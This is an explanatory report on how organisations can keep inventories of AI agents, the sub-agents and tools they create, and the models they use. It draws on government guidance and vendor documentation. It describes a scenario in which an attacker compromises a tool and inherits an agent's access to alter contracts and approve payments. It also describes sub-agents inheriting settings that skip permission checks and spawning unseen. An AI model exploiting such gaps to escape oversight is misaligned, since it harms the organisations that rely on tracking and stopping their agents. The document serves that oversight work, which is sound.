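# Keeping track of AI agents that create sub-agents and tools inside organisations

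## What is an inventory of AI agents, and what is it for?

An inventory of AI agents is the record an organisation keeps of the AI agents it runs, the models and tools those agents rely on, and the people responsible for them. It resembles the lists IT departments have long kept of laptops and software licences. The need for it grew as companies and public bodies moved from AI systems that only produce text to systems that send mail, change database records and place orders. Such an agent holds passwords or keys, and the organisation needs to know which ones. In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically checking it against the agents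 actually running.

### An invoice agent and its parts

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In plain terms, an agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. The model is the trained program, usually a large language model, that interprets the situation and picks the next step. A tool is any function, script, program or service that the agent can call to read or change something.

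Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. Each morning the agent opens the accounts mailbox, reads the new invoices, looks up the matching purchase orders and delivery notes, and compares quantities and prices. If everything agrees, it drafts a payment for a clerk to release, and if not, it writes to the supplier. The company rents the agent's model from an AI developer and uses it over the internet. The agent's tools are the mailbox reader and sender, the order lookup and the function that drafts payments.

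A supplier sends an invoice with 900 lines, and the invoice agent starts a second agent to work through them and return a list of discrepancies. The second agent is a sub-agent, meaning an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The invoice agent is its parent agent. The invoice agent might also write a short script that translates the supplier's part numbers into the company's own. Once an agent can call that script, the script is a tool like the others.

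Agents, models and tools get into an inventory through registration or discovery. Registration means entering them in the inventory, whether a person fills in a form or software does it automatically. Discovery means finding them from the traces they leave, such as network traffic or login records, whether or not anyone registered them. An agent that is running but is not in the inventory is an unregistered agent, which the press often calls a "shadow agent".

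Much of the guidance calls the inventory a "registry" or "register". Agent Axiom's *Agent Inventory, Registry, and Sprawl Control* (2026), a chapter of an online book, distinguishes an inventory, which covers every agent that exists, from a registry, which covers only those that the organisation has recognised and admitted to production. The distinction matters whichever terms are used, because a team that lists only approved agents has nowhere to record an unapproved one when it finds it.

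### What NIST asks for

Item GOVERN 1.6 of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a standard reference for the duty to keep such a record. It calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. NIST's accompanying playbook describes an inventory as an organised database of artifacts relating to an AI system or model, including documentation, links to source code, incident response plans, and names and contact details. With a usable inventory, staff can quickly find out, for example, when a particular model was last refreshed or how many models the organisation has deployed. NIST also suggests that a specific person or team maintain the inventory.

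NIST prefers an inventory that covers every model and system, because a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. As a minimum, it accepts an inventory of high-risk systems and those used in high-stakes settings. This minimum saves less work than it seems to, because an organisation has to review all its systems to find out which ones are high-risk.

GOVERN 1.6 covers AI systems and models, and its playbook entry refers to model risk management, the practice by which banks identify, test and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. A later NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, mentions agents by name. It is a preliminary draft, and NIST took comments on it until January 30, 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft calls for organisations to list models, programming interfaces,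 keys, agents and data, along with "their integrations and permissions". Most of the items other than models concern what a system can access.

### What an entry holds

An entry for the furniture maker's agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and deliveries; draft payments |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable (business); a finance systems engineer (technical) |
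| Model and version | The rented model's name and exact version |
| Tools | Mailbox reader and sender, order lookup, payment drafter |
| Data reached | Supplier bank details, prices, order history |
| Permissions | Read orders and deliveries; write to suppliers; create payment drafts; no power to release payments |
| Identity | Its own account, separate from any clerk's login |
| How to stop it | Disable that account; the duty manager in finance may do so at any hour |
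| Origin and status | Built in March by the finance systems team; in production; next review in September |

Published lists of fields overlap heavily with this one. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a minimal set of controls for small and medium-sized companies, splits ownership between a business owner and a technical owner, since the person who answers for the payments is rarely the person who can repair the software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) includes the date the agent received its access and the date of its next review. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes* has a field for the "stop authority", the person entitled to halt the agent.

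The identity field matters because an agent has to log in to the systems it uses, and the quickest way to arrange that is to lend it an employee's account or one that several programs share. *The Integrator Advantage* advises against both, and cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, including sub-agents. If ten identical copies of the invoice agent run at once and one drafts a payment twice, a shared identifier does not show which copy was responsible.

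The instructions for stopping an agent have to work without relying on the agent. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* therefore asks departments for a pause and disable mechanism external to the agent. Disabling the invoice agent's account meets that condition, but sending it a message telling it to stop does not, because the fault that made stopping necessary may also keep the message from working.

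Commercial records can be less detailed than these lists. A test version of Microsoft's programming interface gives each agent's registration fourteen properties, including a name, a description, owners, the creator, the store or system it came from and the identity it acts under. Each record needs a display name and either an owner or a managing application, so a valid record can lack a human owner. No property records the agent's model or parent agent. An administrator can add further details, such as version and capabilities, to a free-form "agent card", but then a search for every agent on a given model version works only if everybody filled in the card the same way.

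### What organisations use it for

The simplest use of an inventory is to establish who is answerable for each agent. The Canadian guide requires a named role to be accountable for each agent's outcomes, including those of any sub-agents it uses. When an owner leaves, the department must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else has explicitly taken it over. Finding a sub-agent's owner depends on lineage, the recorded chain from a sub-agent or tool back to the agent and the person it came from. In the interviews behind *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that an inventory has to come before any attempt to explain what agents do. One of them said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

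An inventory also lets staff find everything that a flaw affects. The six agencies describe a procurement agent much like the furniture maker's, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because the logs show a trusted identity. An inventory would not have caught this attack, but once somebody has identified the compromised tool, the security team can look up which other agents call it instead of asking every department. They can find the agents that use a defective version of a model in the same way.

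An agent's access is hard to remove when nobody has recorded what it was. To retire the invoice agent, staff have to close its account, cancel its keys to the rented model and withdraw its permission to read the mailbox. *Who Governs the Machine?* treats cancelling credentials and updating the inventory as parts of one procedure. The six agencies would go further and use the inventory to control access, with systems refusing any agent or key that is not listed.

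Auditors need the inventory because logs alone show only what an account did. In its *Agentic AI addendum*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to make accountability traceable to agent actions, with records that others can review and audit. If the logs show the invoice agent's account reading salary data, an auditor needs the purpose and permissions in the agent's inventory entry to tell whether that access was appropriate.

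The remaining use of an inventory is to reveal risks that build up across systems and that no single owner would notice. Suppose the furniture maker has one agent that adds new suppliers to the database, another that matches invoices and a third that releases small payments. Each passed its own review, but together they can pay a supplier that does not exist, with no person involved. Only someone who reads the three inventory entries together will notice this risk. Dependence can also build up across systems. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and accept its actions without checking them. IMDA warns that one early error, such as an invented stock figure, can grow as later steps build on it.

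### Missing, false and leftover entries

An inventory can be wrong because an agent is missing from it. This can happen when someone in the sales department builds an agent, connects it to the customer database and tells nobody. It can also happen because the inventory may not cover every kind of agent. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* presents the company's registry as a unified inventory of all agents operating in an organisation, including those not made by Microsoft. In separate guidance, Microsoft describes the contents as all agents integrated with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. An agent without that integration could easily fit the first description but not the second. The inventory is useless for a missing agent, because nobody will look up, audit or switch off an agent they don't know about.

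An entry can also be false or out of date. The invoice agent may have moved to a newer model in June while its entry still names the old one, or an engineer may have given it permission to release payments during a busy week and never revoked it. Ownership records also go out of date, which is why Microsoft's registry flags agents whose creators have left the organisation. In one respect a false entry is worse than a missing one, because people act on it. A security team searching for agents that use the newer model will miss the invoice agent and report that the search is complete.

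An inventory can also contain entries for agents that no longer exist. These mostly waste time, but an agent's account and keys can keep working after the agent is gone. An administrator who deletes the entry without checking them may remove the last record of a working key that nobody is monitoring.

Counting entries will not reveal any of this. Suppose the furniture maker has 100 running agents and 100 entries. If 15 entries describe agents that somebody switched off last year, and the other 85 each describe a different running agent, then 15 running agents have no entry. The inventory's coverage, the share of existing agents that it contains, is 85%. If 10 of those 85 entries name the wrong owner or model, only 75 running agents have a correct entry, even though the totals match. Agent Axiom warns that without continual checks against live accounts and activity, a registry becomes a "partially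 fictional" picture.

### Why agents are harder to list than other assets

Ordinary inventories are designed for assets that people create slowly and deliberately. A laptop comes with a purchase order, and a new server usually has a project and a budget. *Who Governs the Machine?* takes the same approach to AI, calling for a documented business justification, a named human owner, a security review and a registry entry before deployment. This works for the invoice agent, which somebody spent weeks building, but not for the sub-agent that the invoice agent started at 9:14 to read one long invoice and that had finished by 9:16. No person decided to create the sub-agent, and it finished before any review could have. The furniture maker could therefore follow its registration procedure exactly and still have an incomplete list within hours. The six agencies warn that agents may start sub-agents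 and extend chains of delegation in ways that operators cannot always see. Login systems help little because, as IMDA points out, they are typically designed for a single, unique individual and cope badly when one agent starts several others. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, found no technical standard that covers the whole life of a delegation.

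## How do agents create sub-agents, call other models and write tools?

Agents start sub-agents by calling a tool, much as the invoice agent calls its mailbox reader. A language model only produces text, so every agent needs an ordinary program around the model, usually called a harness, which carries out the model's requests and returns the results. When the model requests a sub-agent, the harness opens a second conversation with a model, gives it a task and some tools, and passes the answer back to the parent agent, without anyone installing anything. The makers of coding agents document these steps best, but the mechanism isn't specific to writing code.

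### Sub-agents inside the parent's process

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic. Its model, Claude, reads the task and short descriptions of the available sub-agents, then decides whether to delegate part of the work. To do so, it writes a message describing the job. The sub-agent starts from that message and its own standing instructions, usually without seeing the main conversation, and returns a single report. Users can ask for a sub-agent by name, but Anthropic says Claude also delegates automatically.

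The sub-agent runs within the parent's session, so a list of the programs running on the computer shows one copy of Claude Code however many sub-agents are running. A sub-agent normally ends when its job is done, though the parent can resume it later under the same ID. By default it has the parent's tools and permissions, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, so its requests to a database or mail server come from the same account as the parent's. If the user has switched off permission prompts for the parent, the sub-agent's own settings cannot switch them back on.

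Claude Code writes each sub-agent's transcript to a file on the user's machine and deletes it after 30 days by default. On screen, a sub-agent that succeeds disappears from the panel at once and from the task list after about 30 seconds. Claude Code can also run a command the company chooses whenever a sub-agent starts or stops, but this produces a record only if somebody set it up beforehand.

By default, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents up to three layers below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once. Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. If each sub-agent took two minutes, a session could run 600 in an hour without exceeding 20 at a time.

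Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has tighter default limits of six open agents and one layer of sub-agents, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Its experimental batch function starts one sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet. Given the supplier's 900-line invoice as a spreadsheet, it would start 900 sub-agents, six at a time, and export a results file listing each row's identifier and status. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, the software developer Simon Willison found the design very similar to Claude Code's.

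According to the same OpenAI page, Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. Later OpenAI documentation describes an "Ultra" setting, open to eligible accounts, at which ChatGPT can delegate suitable work without being asked. A company that relied on the earlier rule to estimate how many sub-agents its staff were running would now need to check which setting those staff use.

In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building workplace agents, a person designs the sub-agents in advance. A "child agent" sits inside the main agent and has no separate authentication or deployment. A "connected agent" has its own settings, including its choice of model, and several main agents can share it. Microsoft advises makers to consider splitting an agent once it has more than 30 to 40 tools and other actions to choose from, because the model starts to confuse them. Splitting gives an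 organisation more agents to track, and Microsoft warns that it also means more to test and govern. Microsoft made these multi-agent systems generally available in March 2026 (*New and improved*, 2026).

### Sub-agents that run as separate programs

Claude Code can also run a session in the background as a separate program. A small background program called the supervisor keeps the session going after the user closes the terminal window and restarts it if it crashes. The supervisor stops the session's program after about an hour without work, but the conversation stays on disk and resumes when somebody replies. The same agent may therefore be running at one check and stopped at the next.

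Background sessions log in with the user's stored credentials, according to Anthropic. Each has an ID and a folder on disk, and a single command lists the sessions in a machine-readable format. The list doesn't show the sub-agents inside each session. A person usually starts these sessions with a shell command, but an agent with permission to run shell commands could presumably do the same.

Claude Code has an experimental feature, agent teams, that lets one session start others as teammates. It is off by default. Each teammate is a full session that can message the rest, and users can give each one its own terminal pane. Anthropic warns that teams can form without anyone asking for one. Claude sometimes names a sub-agent so it can message it later. When the feature is on, naming a sub-agent in an interactive session usually launches a teammate instead, without asking for confirmation. Teammates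 start with nearly all of the lead session's permission settings, including a setting that skips permission checks altogether. When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the file that lists the team's members but keeps the task list.

A parent agent and its sub-agent can come from different companies. OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can start Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI as a child session. The child then keeps its own vendor's kind of record, so anyone tracing which agent started which has to match the child's records to the parent's.

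### Sub-agents on a remote service

With OpenAI's Agents API, the harness runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* explains that the harness sends tool calls to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the customer may host. The developer turns on delegation with one setting when creating the session, and the service supplies the tools for starting, messaging and interrupting sub-agents. A related interface, described in OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, lets a single request produce a tree of sub-agents that share the request's model and tools.

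In the Agents API, sub-agents inherit the main agent's connections to outside tools and the credentials for them, and they all share one file system. If the furniture maker hosted the sandbox, its staff would see files change on one machine, but nothing on the machine itself would show which sub-agent made each edit.

OpenAI's own record is better. The service sends an event with an ID whenever it creates a sub-agent, and the record of the request identifies the agent that made the request, which is lineage in the sense used here. A developer can also look up which sub-agent ran a given command. OpenAI cautions that the stream of events is not a full transcript, but saved records hold each sub-agent's history. These records start out with the vendor, so the furniture maker would have to store the session's ID and retrieve them.

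A remote sub-agent can also belong to someone else. To connect an outside agent to Copilot Studio, a maker enters its web address, writes a name and description for it, and chooses a login method. Microsoft holds the customer responsible for using such agents, but the customer may have no way of knowing if an outside agent starts sub-agents of its own.

One person can direct many agents in this way. Claude Code limits each session to 20 running sub-agents by default, but a user can run several sessions in the background. An employee with five sessions could have 100 sub-agents running at once under one login.

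### Models that nobody entered in the inventory

An inventory entry usually lists one model, but the model used can change from one request to the next. For a Claude Code teammate, the harness uses the model specified in the lead session's request. If the request doesn't specify one, the harness checks the teammate's definition file, then a default setting, and finally uses the lead's own model. A company can restrict the choice to an approved list. If a request specifies a model outside the list, the harness substitutes an approved one and continues, so the definition file may list a model that never ran.

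Vendors also route requests between models automatically. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and handles the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that users are told about each switch and that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests. But an on-screen notice does little to keep an inventory up to date, particularly if the agent works overnight and nobody is reading.

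Fallback similarly substitutes another model when the first is unavailable. The customer lists alternatives, and Claude Code switches a failing sub-agent to the first model on the list that accepts the request. The sub-agent's report then opens with a line noting the change. A company can also set up fallback across vendors, so that requests go to a second AI developer when the first has an outage. The invoice agent would then send supplier bank details to a second company, possibly under a contract that nobody in accounts payable has read.

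Purchased software can call models of its own. Claude Code's screen for background sessions uses a second, smaller model to write a one-line summary of each session, so part of the session's content passes through a model the user didn't select for the task. Updates can also expand what existing software does. Microsoft announced in a notice to administrators that agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot would be able to query other agents for data. It acknowledged that this expanded AI-driven interactions with customer data, and said that existing controls needed no changes. If a customer had accurately listed those agents a month earlier, the update would have made the entries incomplete.

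Open-weight models leave much less evidence of their use. Their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with a suitable computer can download and run them. An employee who runs one on a laptop needs no account with an AI vendor and receives no bill, and after the download the model can work without a network connection. The remaining traces are a large file, a program that loads it and a busy processor. If the employee connects the model to a harness and gives it access to a shared drive, it becomes an agent that appears in no vendor's records.

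The model behind a name can change. Claude Code accepts either an exact model identifier or a short alias such as "sonnet", which names a model family rather than a version. Its built-in agent for searching code, Explore, always used the small Haiku model until a 2026 update. Since then it has used the main conversation's model, up to a ceiling. Anthropic documented the change, but customers' own settings files stayed the same. For scheduled tasks in Anthropic's desktop app, the model menu may read "Default · Set by admin". Anthropic tells users to find out which model that is by running the task and looking at the resulting session.

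### Scripts, skills and plugins

Most agents that write tools do it through a shell, an interface for giving a computer typed commands. The invoice agent's part-number script could begin this way. The model writes twenty lines of code, the harness runs them, and the model reads the output. The code stays in a temporary folder or in the command itself, and it runs with whatever access the parent's session has. The transcript records the command, but that record lasts only as long as the transcript is kept.

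An agent with a shell has no fixed list of tools. Anthropic gives the example of a code-reviewing sub-agent that has no file-editing tools but can still change files through the shell. An inventory entry listing its tools as "read, search, shell" would be correct, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what the agent can do.

A saved script is the same code stored where a later session will find it. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Sub-agent definitions are also plain text files, and Claude will write one on request. Claude Code detects a new definition within seconds in a folder it already watches, and can use it for the next delegated task. If somebody commits the file to a shared code repository, everyone who works from the repository gets it.

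Plugins package skills, sub-agents and connections to tools for people to install together. As a precaution, Claude Code ignores certain fields in a plugin's sub-agent definitions, including those that set permissions or connect new tool servers. A user who needs those fields can copy the definition into a personal or project folder, where the fields take effect. Removing the plugin presumably leaves this copy in place.

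### Local tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A programmer writes one small program, an MCP server, that offers a system's functions to any compatible agent, instead of writing a separate connection for each agent that uses the system. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The harness passes the list to the model. If the model selects a tool, the harness sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

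An MCP server can be remote, with a web address, or local, as a program that the harness starts on the same computer and exchanges text with directly. The exchange with a local server never crosses the company network, although the server may contact other systems. A local server runs under the computer user's account and uses whatever keys its configuration contains. Its main traces are a running program and an entry in a configuration file.

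In Claude Code, a sub-agent's definition can include its own MCP server. The harness connects the server when the sub-agent starts and disconnects it when the sub-agent finishes. The parent never has access to the server's tools, so a list of the parent's tools would not include them. Anthropic's example configuration specifies the latest published version of a server for controlling a web browser, so two runs a week apart could use different code under the same name.

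### Scheduled jobs

Some agents can schedule work to run after their session ends. In Anthropic's desktop app, a user can ask Claude in any session for a daily code review at nine, and the app will start a new session every morning to do it. These local tasks run only while the computer is awake and the app is open. If the app misses several runs, it does one late run to make up for them all. A task can change its own instructions or schedule if a person approves each change. Deleting a task leaves its instruction file on disk until someone removes the folder by hand.

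Cloud scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers, or on the customer's, whether or not the user's laptop is on. A schedule, an event in a code repository or a web request carrying the task's secret token can start them. Each task belongs to one employee's account and is not shared with colleagues, and its messages and code changes appear under that employee's name. According to Anthropic, a new task includes all of the user's connections to outside services unless the user removes them. The service keeps a history of runs, but "succeeded" means only that the session ended without reporting a failure, so someone has to open the transcript to learn whether the run completed the task.

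OpenAI offers something similar for office work. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that run on a schedule or answer requests in the messaging service Slack while their users are away.

### Why persistence matters more than creation

Counting how many things agents create gives a misleading idea of how much there is to keep track of. The average number in existence equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each one lasts (Little's law). Suppose the invoice agent writes 40 throwaway scripts a day and each lasts two minutes. On average, 0.06 of them exist at any moment (80 script-minutes divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day). If the agent also saves one script a week and each stays in use for two years, there will be about 104 saved scripts after two years. An inventory taken then would find almost only saved scripts, even though the agent writes throwaway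 ones 280 times as often.

Persistence also creates new risks. A script that ran once had one input and one user, but a saved script can receive inputs its author never considered, and other agents may come to depend on it. A supplier may renumber its parts while the script goes on translating them the old way. The employee whose account a scheduled job uses may change departments, leaving the job with access that no longer fits anyone's role. Handling these problems takes somebody who knows the script or job exists and has the authority to fix or remove it. That need makes the by-product an asset, though it may not need its own inventory entry.

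A script that runs for only two seconds can still delete a year of orders, and recording the script afterwards would not bring them back. Preventing this requires limiting what the agent may do. A short-lived sub-agent can also leave behind something that lasts, such as a scheduled job or a saved skill, whose origin becomes hard to establish once the transcript is deleted after 30 days.

The table uses Claude Code's and OpenAI's default behaviour where a row concerns their products.

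| Mechanism | Lifetime | Identity used | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent in the parent's process | Usually one task; the parent can resume it | The parent's | Transcript on the user's machine for 30 days |
| Sub-agent as a separate program | Until its work or session ends; background sessions can resume from disk | The user's stored login | A running program and session files; a background session also appears in a list |
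| Sub-agent on a remote service | Within the remote session | Credentials inherited from the main agent | Creation event with an ID; saved history at the vendor |
| Routed or fallback model | One request, or the rest of the conversation | The agent's account with the vendor; a second account if the vendor changes | On-screen notice or a line in the report |
| Model inside purchased software | As long as the feature is on | The software's or the user's | Vendor notices and documentation |
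| Open-weight model on a laptop | Until somebody deletes the file | The laptop user's | Model file, running program, processor load |
| Throwaway script | Seconds or minutes | The session's | Command in the transcript |
| Saved script, skill or agent definition | Until somebody deletes it | That of whoever runs it | File on disk or in a code repository |
| Plugin | Until somebody uninstalls it; copies may remain | That of the session that loads it | Installed files and settings |
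| Local MCP server | One session, or one sub-agent's task | The computer user's, plus keys in its configuration | Running program; configuration entry |
| Local scheduled task | Until somebody deletes it, or one run | The computer user's | Run history; instruction file that outlasts the task |
| Cloud scheduled task | Until somebody deletes it, or one run | The employee's account and connected services | Run history at the vendor; actions under the employee's name |

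## What should count as one entry?

The furniture maker's invoice agent could be one entry in the inventory, three or several hundred, depending on what the company counts. Suppose the company has installed the agent at its head office and at two subsidiaries. Each site has its own mailbox and account for the agent, and each copy runs once every working morning. The company could list any of five things.

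| Unit | Entries for the invoice agent | What staff can learn from an entry | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case (paying suppliers) | 1, shared with other agents | Why the company uses AI here, and who answers for the result | Which agents do the work |
| Definition (instructions, model and tools) | 1 | What a flaw in the model or a tool would affect | Where copies run and whose data they reach |
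| Installed copy | 3 | Who owns the agent at that site and how to stop it | A defect that all three copies share |
| Single run | About 750 a year | What happened on a particular morning | Who is responsible between runs |
| Identity or credential | 3 accounts | What the agent can reach, and how to cut it off | Several agents behind one account |

Agents that add suppliers, match invoices and release payments could together pay a supplier that doesn't exist, and only an entry for the use case would group them. The use case also stays the same when the company replaces one agent with another. Executive Order 13960 (2020) told US federal agencies to list their AI by use case. But a use case is a poor guide to the software, and the EU's register of high-risk AI lists systems instead. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the register records that a system exists and who provides it,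 but doesn't tie that record to how the system behaves when it runs. A company using a registered system could not learn from the record how many copies of the system it has.

Accounts are easy to count because login software already lists them, but this count misses sub-agents that borrow their parent's account. The total also depends on which record is counted. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's directory of agent accounts, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials, while each "agent identity" created from it holds permissions and appears in the logs. Microsoft gives the example of a retailer with three agents, for store stock, product comparison and supplier stock, that run side by side under one blueprint. The retailer would have one agent if it counted credentials and three if it counted identities.

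The installed copy is the most practical basis for an inventory, provided its entry also names the use case, the version of the definition and the account. Staff can then search by any of these, and the runs can stay in the logs. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted to see where each agent is deployed and whether it is active, and a definition alone has no location or status. An installed copy may run as several replicas, which are identical processes that share the workload. If head office runs ten replicas of the invoice agent, they need only one entry because they have the same owner and permissions.

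### Three true answers to "How many agents do we have?"

The choice of unit matters much more when agents create sub-agents. Suppose a larger company has 300 approved agents, each of which starts 40 sub-agents a day, and each sub-agent runs for four minutes. The agents create 300 × 40 = 12,000 sub-agents a day, and an average of 12,000 × 4 / 1,440, or about 33, are running at any moment.

"How many agents do we have?" therefore has three correct answers. The company has 300 agents that somebody approved and is responsible for, it started 12,000 sub-agents today, and an average of about 33 sub-agents were running at any moment over the whole day. If all the work happened in eight office hours, about 100 sub-agents would be running during those hours and none at night. Many companies schedule their scans at night, so those scans would find no sub-agents running.

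Giving every sub-agent an entry would produce 4.38 million entries in a year, nearly all for sub-agents that no longer exist. Spending one minute on each would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts. Software could create the entries automatically, but nobody could review them all, and the 300 entries that somebody can act on would be hard to find.

The choice also changes the reported coverage. Suppose the company has entries only for its 300 approved agents. Its coverage is 100% if a sub-agent belongs to its parent's entry. If each sub-agent counts separately, coverage is about 90% at any moment (300 of 333) and 2.4% over a day (300 of 12,300). A manager could raise the figure from 2.4% to 100% by redefining the unit, without finding any more agents, so any coverage figure needs its unit stated beside it.

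### Where registries and papers disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "instance". Microsoft advises one identity for each "logical agent" by default and tells customers not to create more for replicas. But its list of best practices recommends a "unique identity per agent instance". The two recommendations are consistent if "instance" means an installed agent, and in Microsoft's Agent 365 an instance is a specific deployment of a blueprint. IF4IT also makes the instance its unit of registration.

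The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) treats each running agent as one entry. An agent registers when it begins to operate in a deployment, sends regular signals that it is still working, and deregisters when it stops. If all 12,000 sub-agents followed the protocol, the server would receive 24,000 registration and deregistration messages a day. That would give an excellent live count, but the protocol's example registration message has no field for an owner.

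Cloud companies build their registries around components. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) registry, a record for an MCP server lists all the server's tools, according to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, so the tools have no records of their own. Google Cloud automatically registers supported agents when customers deploy them on its service, and it gives standalone skills their own records with a revision history. A customer registering an endpoint, an address that software can call, can easily pick the wrong option and create an agent record instead. This adds one to the agent count, and policies written for endpoints do not apply.

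*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry systems, whose records range from descriptions of MCP servers to signed statements about an agent's abilities. One of them, the AGNTCY directory, calculates each record's identifier from its contents, so correcting a spelling mistake produces a new identifier. Anyone counting identifiers would then count the same agent twice.

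Few of these designs deal with sub-agents that nobody planned. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a coordinating agent searches a registry for sub-agents with the skills it needs, and the search returns only published ones, not drafts or retired versions. This suits specialist sub-agents that a team designed in advance. The sub-agent that reads a 900-line invoice would have no record in the registry, because its parent writes its instructions on the spot. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) propose a registry of versioned descriptions that list each agent's dependencies. They recognise that agents can generate other agents and conclude that existing directories are not sufficient for that case.

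Papers also disagree about what qualifies as an agent. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) offers a sensible core test: a model makes decisions, has access to tools and acts with delegated authority. But its full definition also requires an owner, an identity and an evaluation record. A company that used the full definition for its inventory would exclude the agents it most needs to find, such as one that somebody in sales built without telling anyone.

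These differences cause errors when a company combines several lists. IF4IT treats each platform's registry as a source for the company's inventory, because a registry covers only the agents built on that platform and uses the platform's own identifiers. If the invoice agent has three identities in Microsoft's directory and one record in AWS's registry, adding the totals gives four agents. The company has to match these records to the agent's three installed copies before counting.

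### How cloud computing records short-lived machines

Cloud engineers faced a similar problem with servers and containers that software creates and removes as demand changes. A container is a packaged program that runs isolated from others on the same machine. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing containers, runs them in small groups called pods. The Kubernetes documentation page *Pods* describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities" that people rarely create directly. An engineer writes a template, and a program called a controller creates pods from it and replaces any that fail.

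To set up a group of servers on AWS, a customer supplies a launch template, which defines each server's configuration, and a minimum and maximum number of servers. Software then adds and removes servers as demand changes, but never exceeds the maximum, according to AWS's *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?*. An engineer who knows the template and the maximum doesn't need a list of the servers to know what could be running.

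At least one government inventory rule makes the same distinction. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires civilian federal agencies to find the devices on their networks and check them for vulnerabilities. CISA's *BOD 23-01* guidance limits this duty to "non-ephemeral" assets with a network address and explicitly excludes containers. Servers and virtual machines are still covered, so the machine that hosts the containers will often be on the list.

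Individual containers should be recorded in logs that outlast them. Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture* calls for log storage with a lifecycle independent of containers, pods and the machines they run on. Snapshots can't replace these logs because they miss most short-lived sub-agents. A daily snapshot of the company with 300 agents would catch about 33 of that day's 12,000 sub-agents, or 0.3%. AWS sells a service that records changes to a customer's resources continuously or periodically, and warns that periodic recording misses changes to resources that start and stop within 24 hours. Customers can also exclude short-lived resources from the AWS record, which reduces its volume but leaves no history of them unless another log exists.

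The comparison with agents is imperfect because two containers from the same template start with the same code, whereas a parent agent writes a new task for each sub-agent. Although nobody can record in advance what every sub-agent will do, an inventory entry can list what they can access.

### Registering the parent and logging its children

An organisation applying the cloud practice to agents would register the parent agent, state the range of what it may create, and log each sub-agent individually. The furniture maker could add the following to its entry for the invoice agent at head office.

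| Part of the range | Limit for the invoice agent's sub-agents |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare sections of long invoices with orders |
| Model | The parent's model only |
| Tools and data | Order lookup and the invoice in question; no mail and no payment drafts |
| Number | 20 at once, 200 a day |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes; no sub-agents or scheduled jobs of their own |
| Log for each sub-agent | Its own ID, the parent's ID and version, the task, the model used and every tool call; kept for a year on a separate system |

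The main argument for this arrangement is that people make the important decisions when they approve the parent. They choose its owner, its access and how to stop it, and a separate entry for each sub-agent would only repeat those choices 40 times a day. The arrangement also fits *Asset management* (2021), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which defines an asset for security purposes as something that people must configure or manage, or that an incident could affect. Nobody configures a four-minute sub-agent separately, and it would be gone by the time anyone investigated an incident. The supplier records it read would still be there, and they are also assets.

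*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a separate identifier for every running copy, including sub-agents. Recording the identifier in a log meets that need without an inventory entry for each copy. Microsoft advises against creating a directory identity for every meeting or document, and suggests using session identifiers to tell interactions apart. It does support temporary identities that an agent creates for one session and deletes afterwards, although this adds an unpredictable delay.

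The log should record the parent's version because changing a template does not alter what is already running. In Kubernetes, existing pods keep the old settings until new ones replace them. A sub-agent that started before the invoice agent was corrected may also keep following the old instructions, and an investigator would need to know that.

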